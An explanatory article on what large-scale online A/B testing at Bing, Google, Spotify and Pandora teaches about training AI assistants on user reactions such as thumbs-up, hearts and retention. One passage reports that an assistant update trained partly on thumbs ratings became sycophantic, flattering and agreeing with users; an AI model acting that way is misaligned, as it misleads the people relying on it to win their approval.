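# What large-scale online A/B testing reveals about optimizing models on user reactions

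## What is an online A/B test, and how do user reactions shape an assistant?

In an online A/B test, the operator of a website or app shows different versions of it to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. The theory goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work at an English agricultural station in the 1920s. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) handbook on A/B testing, lists 14 companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Netflix, that each run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year.

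Companies now develop AI assistants (chatbots and coding tools built on large language models) in a similar way. They record thumbs-up, emoji, accepted suggestions and return visits, and use them to train the next version or to choose between candidates for it. Web companies have been doing something like this for more than two decades, so their experience can help show what happens to a product when user reactions shape it. How far that experience applies to assistants depends on details of both procedures.

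### How a test works

In 2012 an employee of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested merging the title of each ad with the line of text below it. The idea waited more than six months until a developer coded it and tested it on a random share of users. It raised revenue by 12 percent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, as Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount. Nobody had predicted this, and the usual argument for testing is that people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

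The existing version is the control and the changed one is the treatment. Software assigns each user to one or the other with a pseudo-random calculation on the user's identifier, so the same person gets the same version on every visit. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are otherwise similar, and a difference in behaviour too large for chance must come from the change. A correlation alone doesn't show that one thing caused another. For example, subscribers to Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages cancel less often, because heavy users run into more errors and also stay longer.

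Take an invented recipe site with 20,000 users, half of whom see larger photographs. The metric is the number of recipes a user opens in two weeks. Control users open 4.00 on average and treatment users 4.15, and in both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual users scatter around the average, is 5. The difference in means is 0.15. Its standard error, roughly how far that difference would bounce around if the site repeated the experiment with fresh users, is

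$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{10{,}000}+\frac{5^2}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.071.$$

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives a range from 0.01 to 0.29. The range just excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. If the photographs made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in fewer than 5 percent of such tests. The site would probably launch the photographs. With 5,000 users instead of 20,000, the standard error would double, and the same gap would be only weak evidence that the photographs had an effect.

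The 5 percent chance of a false positive applies to a single comparison. A team that tests four useless changes in independent comparisons has an 18.5 percent chance of at least one false positive (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013, *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*). Developers who test one candidate model after another face the same problem. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which covers the model behind a widely used coding assistant, cautions that its significance levels do not control false positives across the whole search for candidates.

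### Why the user is the unit

The recipe site randomized users and then averaged over users. Suppose an assistant's developer randomizes users but averages over messages, counting each message as an independent observation. Most of the apparent increase in sample size is illusory, because someone who gives thumbs-up freely does so repeatedly, and that person's twentieth message adds little information beyond the first nineteen.

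*Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) gives the size of the error for the simplest case. If every user contributes $m$ observations, and differences between users account for a share $\rho$ of the total variance, the true variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what the naive formula gives. With 20 messages per user and $\rho = 0.1$, that factor is 2.9. In the paper's simulation, which used 1,000 clusters of unequal size to represent light and heavy users, the naive standard error was 0.0052, while the true standard error was 0.0090. Underestimating the standard error by that much raises a nominal 5 percent false alarm rate to about 25 percent.

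The problem can be worse in real data. Bakshy and Eckles ran A/A tests, randomly splitting Facebook users into groups that had received identical treatment. About 5 percent of such comparisons should come out significant. With two weeks of data on search clicks, the method that treated observations as independent found a "significant" difference nearly half the time. Grouping the observations by user brought the error rate back to about 5 percent. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding faults in working systems.

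The same mistake appears in research on assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to three models and compared how often they left a heart emoji on a reply. They computed significance as if the million prompts in each group were independent. One model's rate of hearts was 9.7 percent above the baseline ($p = 0.034$) and another's was 28 percent above it. If the true standard error were 1.7 times theirs, as in the simulation by Deng and colleagues, only the larger effect would still be significant. Nobody outside Meta knows the right correction for hearts, which are rare, but the smaller result is less certain than its $p$-value suggests.

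The two standard fixes are to compute one figure per user and average those, or to keep the per-message rate and use a variance formula that treats it as a ratio of two per-user averages. The choice affects the estimate as well as the error bar, because the first method counts every user equally and the second counts every message equally. In the simulation, the largest sixth of the clusters produced about 60 percent of the observations and had the highest click rate. The average was 0.67 with every observation counted equally and just under 0.5 with every cluster counted equally. A change that pleases heavy users and annoys everyone else can therefore improve the per-message average while worsening the per-user average.

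Some experimenters deliberately randomize smaller units, such as conversations, instead of people. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests of software agents that assigned each new conversation to a version, so one person could use several versions in the same test. This works for comparing ratings of conversations, but it cannot show whether a version brings people back, since the same people used more than one.

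### What counts as winning

Companies sort their metrics on a scale from single clicks to results for the whole business. Engagement is what a user does with one item or answer, such as clicking, liking, replying or spending time on it. Retention is whether a user comes back to the product after a given time. Conversion is whether a user takes a step that the company wants, often a paid one. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes recommendations on the website of the software company Autodesk, where a test logged trial starts, installations and orders as well as clicks.

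The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure, or weighted set of measures, used to decide which version wins. Kohavi, Tang and Xu require that it be measurable within the test and that there be reason to believe it drives the long-term goal. Bing weighs revenue against signs of a good experience, such as sessions per user, because using revenue alone would favour filling the page with ads.

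A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse, even if the test's main measure improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses guardrails to decide whether to launch a change. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and every guardrail must pass a test showing that it has not fallen by more than a margin fixed beforehand. A test meant to increase music listening might use podcast minutes as a guardrail, to make sure that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. Finding "no significant drop" in podcast minutes would not be enough, because a small test may have too few users to detect a drop. Spotify's rule also includes separate checks for harm, such as a rise in the share of users whose app crashes, and for whether the experiment itself ran properly.

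The common claim that a platform "maximizes engagement" can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a workshop of platform employees and academics, distinguishes four levels at which a company can pursue a metric.

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Which items a user sees, and in what order | Predicted probability of a click; predicted quality |
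| Launch decision | Whether a change goes to everyone, usually after one to two weeks of testing | Change in clicks, items viewed, quality |
| Holdback goal | What a team's changes have achieved together, usually over 6 to 12 months | Change in items viewed, daily users, quality |
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole company is on target | Daily users, revenue, quality |

A holdback is a random group that goes without the changes for months or years so that the company can measure their long-run effect. The launch decision and the holdback goal are based on comparisons between randomized groups. The ranking formula uses predictions, and the company goal is a running total that rises and falls for many reasons besides product changes. The goals at these levels can also conflict. A platform may rank by predicted clicks and still refuse to launch a change that reduces its daily users,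 in which case it is using clicks as a means to get return visits.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later steps that turn the model into an assistant. The company first fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Then it applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

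People cannot rate every response in a process that runs through so many of them, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating. The usual data are pairs of responses to the same prompt with a note of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the standard formula takes the probability that someone prefers response A to response B to be

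$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Public reactions seldom come in pairs, so Han and colleagues used a simpler model that reads up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, then estimates the probability that the user will leave a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10 percent had hearts.

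Most systems combine several rewards, and the weights matter a good deal. Han and colleagues fixed the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.3. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from the starting model. A reward model is fit to past data, so its scores may be unreliable for responses unlike any it has seen.

### Three routes from reaction to model

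User reactions can serve as a reward during training if each reaction can be tied to a particular response. Thumbs, emoji and whether the user writes back all meet this condition. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried five signals for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, including hearts, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy and made limited use of two, continuation and thumbs-up. The system generated several replies to real users' messages, and models that predicted these two reactions helped select the best replies as examples for the next round of fine-tuning. The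 reward in reinforcement learning came mainly from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging.

User reactions can also shape an assistant through A/B tests that compare finished models. These tests can use measures that aren't tied to a single response, such as retention and sales. In small tests before a launch, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests, typically with 10 percent of traffic in each group, and measured "engagement breadth" and "engagement depth". Breadth is the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active, which is closer to retention than to engagement as defined above. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth can be misleading because the model under test can affect who is active. A model that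 drove away casual users would raise depth even if no one used the product more.

Choosing among candidates can also become a training method if a company repeats it often enough. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop in which software writes new versions of an assistant's prompt, the instructions that steer it. One to three versions that pass a clinical review then run against the current one for about 48 hours. They are compared by the share of users who return the next day, and the cycle repeats. Retention therefore shapes the assistant even though no reward model has learned to predict it.

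Developers can also use reactions to predict how users will respond to a new model before any of them try it. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting model to score the replies of ten successive chatbots to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The chatbots' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues proposed using the score, along with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to block releases that users would like less, but warned that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict. None of the ten chatbots had been trained directly on hearts, though. When the same predictor supplies the training reward, a high score shows at least that the training worked, but users may not respond as predicted.

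Offline scores and live tests can also disagree because a fixed set of prompts holds the questions constant, while real users change what they ask according to the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this feedback can lead the two methods to rank the same pair of models differently. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), written by experimentation specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Netflix and elsewhere, accordingly recommends offline evaluation for screening ideas, live experiments for judging the promising ones, and holdbacks for measuring cumulative long-term effects. OpenAI's 2025 account of its process describes offline evaluations and live tests but doesn't mention holdbacks.

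## Why can a worse product win an A/B test?

During one experiment at Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2012 that these users made over 10 percent more queries each than the control group and brought in over 30 percent more revenue. Bing's top executives judged the business by its share of all web queries and its revenue per search, so the broken version won by the company's own goals.

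The experiment correctly measured the bug's effect, which was to make people search more and click on more ads. People who hadn't found what they wanted rephrased the query and searched again, and the ads looked more useful next to bad results. It would have been a mistake to take the extra searches as a sign of a better search engine. Kohavi and colleagues compare the situation to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

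### Splitting up the query count

Bing's query share is the number of queries on Bing divided by the number on all search engines. Bing can easily count its own monthly queries, which are the product of three terms:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose that 10,000 people get the normal version and 10,000 get the buggy one, with these invented monthly figures:

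| | Normal version | Buggy version, during the test | Buggy version, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Sessions per user | 10.0 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Queries per session | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Total queries | 200,000 | 220,500 | about 181,700 |

During the test, the buggy version gets 10 percent more queries, although each person visits slightly less often. If dissatisfaction builds up and 5 percent of users leave, it ends up with 9 percent fewer queries, but a two-week test would be over long before then.

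Pop-up ads similarly won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term, according to Greg Linden, who worked there. Amazon removed them months later, after the team showed that they were hurting customer happiness and revenue in the long term. Linden gives no figures for the loss, but Google later ran long experiments to measure delayed harm of this kind from its own search ads.

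### Sessions per user

Experimenters can't pick a winner by the number of users, because they decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues would minimize it only if users complete their task, which is hard to observe. They made the remaining measure, sessions per user, a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

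Later work at Bing supports their distrust of query counts. In *Measuring Metrics*, Dmitriev and Wu (2016) checked common search metrics against past experiments whose changes a panel of analysts had judged good or bad for users. The panel had reviewed each experiment with its owner, using user studies and feedback as well as the metrics. More queries per user, more queries per session and a higher ad click rate all tended to go with changes the panel judged bad. Bing's analysts had picked these experiments because they were interesting, so the pattern may be weaker among ordinary ones.

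Sessions per user had the lowest agreement with the panel's labels, mostly because it rarely changed. The agreement score counted only experiments in which a metric changed significantly in the right direction, so a metric that never changes scores zero even if it is never wrong. Dmitriev and Wu explain that people need about the same amount of web search whatever Bing does. To use Bing more, they have to use another search engine less, and few people change that habit during a short test.

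The statistics make this worse. By a standard approximation, the smallest relative change that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{n}}\times\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}},$$

where $n$ is the number of users in each group. Suppose that in the invented example the standard deviation equals the mean for both queries and sessions. With 10,000 users per group, the smallest reliably detectable change is then 4 percent. The test would almost certainly pick up the 10 percent rise in queries, but it would have only about a 29 percent chance of picking up the 2 percent fall in sessions. The experimenters would probably see a large, significant gain and no significant loss.

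Real effects on sessions per user are usually smaller than that. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) assume for illustration that these effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 percent across Bing's experiments. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting an effect of 0.25 percent would take more than 2.5 million users in each group. A gain of 2 percent would be so far outside the usual range that Kohavi and colleagues would look for a bug.

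Running the test longer doesn't help much either. For most metrics, extra days bring in extra users and the confidence interval narrows. With sessions per user, the standard deviation grows faster than the mean over the weeks, because some people return often and others rarely. In Bing's data, this extra variation cancelled nearly all the benefit of the larger sample over 31 days. The remedy is to put more users into the test each day, which leaves fewer for other experiments.

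Sessions per user does sometimes move. It rose in a Bing experiment with 3.8 million users, in which Microsoft blocked malware on people's computers from inserting extra ads into the results page. People also found results faster, and annual revenue went up by several million dollars. So a large enough test can show that a change is good for both users and revenue.

Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide by the company's experimentation team, concludes that sessions per user is a poor measure of success but a good guardrail in a well-optimized product, where it is hard to raise but can easily fall. This guardrail still needs a large test, because a small one can miss a real drop. For the same reason, Spotify doesn't accept "no significant drop" as proof that podcast listening is unharmed.

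Microsoft was still using sessions per user as a reference metric in 2026. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe a newer metric that uses clicks, scrolling and rephrased queries to estimate whether each search succeeded. Across about 4,000 experiments, it changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. To check whether it moved in the right direction, they also looked at 12 experiments in which sessions per user had changed significantly. The new metric agreed in seven, showed no significant change in four and moved the opposite way in one. This is encouraging, but 12 experiments is a small sample, and most of the agreement came from changes to search ranking, with much less from changes to the interface or to how the product makes money.

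### When the same action can mean success or frustration

According to *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a metric that decides tests should move in a direction that matches the effect on users, and it should be sensitive enough to move when there is an effect. Sessions per user is not very sensitive. Queries per user is more dangerous because it can move strongly in the wrong direction.

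A worse product can win an A/B test because the same action can signal success or frustration. A second query may come from someone who has just learned something and wants to know more, or from someone who got a useless page. Clicks are ambiguous too, and have become more so as search engines answer more questions directly on the results page. Hwang and colleagues asked trained judges to watch recordings of Bing search sessions and decide whether each search had succeeded. Judged by their decisions, a rule that counts every click as a success and everything else as a failure would have been wrong about 53.2 percent of the searches without a click and 6.5 percent of those with one. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these rates don't apply to Bing as a whole, and the judges inferred success from the recordings without asking the users.

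In one experiment, a new ranking model increased clicks but seemed to reduce the number of people who got their answer without clicking. Clicks alone would have shown a clear gain, but the team counted both outcomes, found no significant overall improvement, and kept working on the model instead of launching it.

A better product can lose for the same reason. Microsoft tested a redesigned page on its Office website. Purchases were hard to track, so it counted clicks on purchase links instead. Clicks per user fell by 64 percent. The new page showed the price, so fewer people clicked, but those who did were much more likely to buy. Kohavi and colleagues attribute the error to assuming that a fixed share of clicks turns into sales.

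Clicks can also increase when users are no better off. A team that makes its own feature more prominent will usually get more clicks on it, often at the expense of the rest of the page. When Bing removed some related searches in a test with over 10 million users, clicks moved elsewhere on the page, but the share of people who clicked on nothing did not change significantly. In another Bing test, extra code made the page slightly slower and recorded clicks went up. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing was recording more of the clicks people made, not that people were clicking more. When a user leaves a page, some browsers drop the message that reports the click, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive.

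For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent of queries per session is messages per conversation. Suppose three people ask for help with a spreadsheet formula. One gets a correct formula and leaves after one message. Another gets a wrong formula and sends four more messages to get it fixed. The third gets a correct formula, becomes curious about how it works and asks four follow-up questions. The message counts are 1, 5 and 5. If longer conversations count as better, the assistant scores worst with the person it helped immediately and gets the same score with the other two.

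The Bing decomposition also applies here, because messages per user equal conversations per user times messages per conversation. Conversations per user is probably the better metric, but people also start a new conversation when the old one went wrong. Measuring whether someone comes back on another day with a new task avoids some of this confusion. The product's purpose also matters, so Meta's use of continued conversation as a signal makes more sense for a social chatbot, where conversation is much of the point, than for a coding tool.

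### A model of inconsistent preferences

Bing's users presumably meant to search again. But people also keep doing things they would rather stop, and their behaviour can then mislead even a company that only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

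In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item in front of it, while the reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time one item takes.
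- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. After that the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps going. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are therefore

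$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both are zero. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$.

Take $W=1$, $v=3$ and $q=0.5$, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session $T$ | Net benefit $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
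| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Each step down to $p=0.8$ would win an A/B test on session length but make the user worse off. The most engaging version leaves the user with no benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness changes. If $p$ drops one step further, the user quits. The researchers suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

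Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises from one half to two thirds, the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The user again goes from two items to three, but the net benefit rises from 4 to 6. A test that measured only session length could not distinguish this from the change to $p=0.5$, which also gave three items but cut the net benefit to 3.

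Engagement can mislead even if the impulsive self plays no part. If $p$ stays at 0 while $q$ rises to two thirds and $v$ falls from 3 to 2, the user consumes three items instead of two, but the net benefit falls from 4 to 3. Each item is less useful, and the user needs more of them to finish the task. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. The Bing bug is much more like this than like a bowl of chips. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

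Moreishness can also come with real enjoyment. If $v$ rises from 3 towards 5 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, with the other values as before, the net benefit climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at $p=0.5$, then falls, reaching zero at about $p=0.88$, where sessions average more than nine items. A platform that kept raising session length would help its users at first and then start to harm them, but the test results would look the same throughout.

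Choosing the most engaging content gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. For example, if every item has a value of 3 and $p$ never exceeds 0.1, the loss in the model is at most a third of a unit. But a platform can't tell from session length alone whether its content meets these conditions.

The model shows what could happen, but it doesn't estimate $p$ for any real product. It assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit and that their tastes don't change with use, so it leaves out habit formation. It also gives no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is worthwhile in itself, whatever the viewer would say on reflection, will object less to long sessions.

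### Is behaviour more reliable than what people say?

Experimenters have reasons to trust what users do over what they say. Surveying users about every change would annoy them and cost too much, and many wouldn't reply. Microsoft notes that people with middling opinions answer satisfaction surveys less often than those who are very happy or very unhappy, while behaviour logs cover nearly everyone. People may also misremember what they did, or claim to want more serious content than they actually open. Experiments with social media feeds have found that stated preferences and clicks can favour different content, but this alone doesn't show which to trust.

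The usual argument for testing is that people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. This gives weaker support for trusting users' behaviour. It can't show that the behaviour reflects what is good for them, because testers judge the predictions by metrics based on that same behaviour. By those metrics, anyone who predicted that the Bing bug would hurt the product was wrong.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept much of the case for using behavioural data, and they don't propose replacing it with surveys, which produce far less data. A platform could instead survey a small number of users to find out whether satisfaction rises with session length. If it does, the platform can rely on its behavioural data with more confidence. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform might help people stop sooner. The survey answers still have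 to be roughly right, but the platform depends on them much less than it would if they decided every test.

Visits are also more informative than session length, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to visit. Falling visits combined with longer sessions are therefore a warning. People with better things to do leave first. In the worked case, a user with $W=1$ keeps visiting until $p$ passes 0.8, but one with $W=1.5$ quits once $p$ passes two thirds. This is a theoretical justification for Bing's choice of sessions per user, but it only holds when people visit deliberately. When they come across a platform's videos embedded on other sites, the reflective self doesn't get to decide whether to visit.

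A platform can also change how easy it is to stop. An inserted break gives people a chance to think about whether they want to continue. Those who are still interested will carry on, so if many people leave, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay does the opposite by removing a point at which people might choose to stop. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These are still A/B tests on what people do, but to interpret the results, the platform needs some idea of how the design affects self-control.

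## Do short-term gains last once users have had time to adapt?

Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse to see how users would adapt. As with the accidental bug, people put more effort into rephrasing their queries, but they gradually lost confidence in the search engine and came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the public cases in which an early result was misleading. The paper grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

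User learning is a lasting change in behaviour caused by what a product has shown people. It can shrink an early gain, enlarge it or turn it into a loss. Few tests would catch such a change, because most last two weeks or less, and running a test for longer is not enough by itself to measure user learning.

### How Google measured user learning

Google earns money when people click on search ads, so its ads team wanted to know whether today's ads affect people's willingness to click on later ones. The team calls a fall in that willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running a longer test wasn't enough to answer this. The immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the ad system, and this variation can be larger than the effect of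 users adapting. If the gap between two groups narrows from October to December, the cause may be adaptation or Christmas shopping. The team found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model, so it changed the design of the experiment.

Suppose that version B of a results page shows more ads than version A. One group has used B for three months, and everyone else has used A. These are invented numbers of ad clicks per 1,000 searches:

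| | Now seeing A | Now seeing B |
|---|---|---|
| Users accustomed to A | 100 | 120 |
| Users accustomed to B | 93 | 112 |

An ordinary A/B test compares 100 with 112 and finds a gain of 12 percent, which combines two effects. The top row shows the immediate effect. B gets 20 percent more clicks from people who aren't used to it, because it shows them more ads. Each column shows the effect of learning. People used to B click about 7 percent less than others looking at the same page.

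Google's first method measures the left-hand column. After the test, both groups get version A, and the team compares 93 with 100. This is an A/A test between groups with different histories. Because both groups see the same version at the same time, seasons and system updates affect them alike, and any difference must come from the earlier months. The team also compares the groups on A before the test to check that they start the same.

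But the first method gives a result only after the test, which may have lasted several months. The second method uses the right-hand column and gives results during the test. Each day, software picks a new random set of users from a large pool that normally gets A and shows them B for that day only, so they never have time to adapt. The team compares these users (120) with those who have had B all along (112). Repeating the comparison daily shows how users adapt over time.

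Google identified users by cookies, the small files that label a browser. People who delete their cookies look like new users, so critics asked whether the measured learning was only a peculiarity of long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicts how much users learn, and that there is no obvious reason for ad quality to predict a flaw in cookies. Larger changes to the ads also produced larger effects. This answers the objection well, but a comparison of click rates still leaves out people who have stopped searching.

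Microsoft found the same kind of learning by accident. Bing reused groups of users from one experiment in the next, and Kohavi and colleagues traced some baffling results to the earlier experiments. In one case, two groups had the same version for 7 days, different versions for 47 days and then the same version again. Their sessions per user continued to differ until about the third week after the experiment. In another, a bug had given people a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour still hadn't fully recovered. Microsoft treated these lingering effects as contamination and began to reshuffle users between experiments, but they also show that a bad version can affect people long after they stop seeing it.

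### How people come to ignore ads

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of Google's ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fits this reasonably well:

$$L(t)=L_\infty\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)$$

Here $L(t)$ is the learned change in willingness to click after time $t$, $L_\infty$ is the level at which it settles, and $k$ is the speed of learning. One value of $k$ was good enough for all ten changes, but $L_\infty$ varied with the quality of the ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures quality by how relevant an ad is and how good the page behind it is. People look at later ads less after seeing or clicking on poor ones, and more after seeing good ones. The number of ads matters too, as Greg Linden explains in *Focus on the Long-term* (2022),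 because a company has to use lower-quality ads to fill more slots, which reduces the average quality.

The team had very few data points for the model because each one was a separate study, usually about three months long. The team also found the effects of changes to the look of the page much harder to predict than the effects of changes to which ads appear.

A short test can miss most of a change's effect. Participants in a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, the effect reaches only 28 percent of its final size after two weeks and 88 percent after three months. After two days, the length of SAGE's test cycles for an assistant's prompt, it would be below 5 percent. Assistants' users may adapt at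 a different speed, though Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may have a similar problem.

Because of its findings, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It found especially strong learning on smartphones, and over two years it cut ads in mobile search by about 50 percent. The essay *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* quotes the original paper's account of one step, which Google extended to another 10 percent of traffic each week for ten weeks. Click rates jumped as soon as a group got the new version, because the remaining ads were better, and then kept climbing. Groups that switched earlier had higher click rates than groups that switched later, as expected if people were learning that the ads were worth looking at.

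Google estimated that the reduction would raise revenue in the long run, a stronger claim than that people learn to ignore ads. In the invented example, version B still gets 12 percent more clicks after three months. Willingness to click would have to fall by a sixth to cancel the immediate gain. Hohnhold and colleagues report "positive user experience and business impact" from the mobile cut but give no revenue figures. As the essay points out, they also don't separate the effect on clicking from the effect on how many people stayed or how much they searched.

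The debate inside Google also continued after the cut. According to Slashdot's *Google Search Upgrades Make It Harder for Websites to Win Traffic*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the company tested a fourth ad above its search results in 2015 and made it a regular feature by 2016. Some employees objected that this could make the results worse, but one person familiar with the discussions said Google was under pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations.

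### Pandora's 21 months

Google's studies measure how people respond to the ads they see, while an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, measured whether people kept using the product at all. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10 percent formed a control group with the usual four breaks an hour, averaging 1.5 ads each. Everyone kept the same treatment throughout, and new listeners joined the groups at random.

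The groups differed less than planned because Pandora didn't always have a suitable ad to play and the experiment covered only its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80 percent of listening. The table compares the two extreme groups with the control group. Pandora set the control group's listening to 100 to keep the real figures confidential.

| | Fewest ads | Control | Most ads |
|---|---|---|---|
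| Ads per hour, whole experiment | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Hours listened, final month | 101.8 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Days active, final month | 101.7 | 100 | 97.4 |

Across all the groups, one extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent in the final month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.9 to 2.3 percent. A 10 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2 percent at the start and 0.7 percent by the end. The gap between the groups kept growing for about a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have shown that more ads reduce listening, but it could have underestimated the loss by a factor of three.

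People mostly responded by using Pandora less often. Goli and colleagues attribute 40 percent of the lost hours to people who didn't listen at all in the final month, 42 percent to fewer days of listening among those who did, and 18 percent to less listening per active day. The split is approximate because the people who stay may differ from those who leave, but a second analysis that followed listeners over time supported the same conclusion. A guardrail on session length would have missed most of the loss. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the decision to visit is a better indicator of a product's value than the length of the visit.

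Extra ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, based on a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months, reports that subscriptions stabilized in under six months, while listening took more than a year. A team that checked after six months would have seen the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening, and could easily have misjudged the trade-off even if neither effect ever changed direction.

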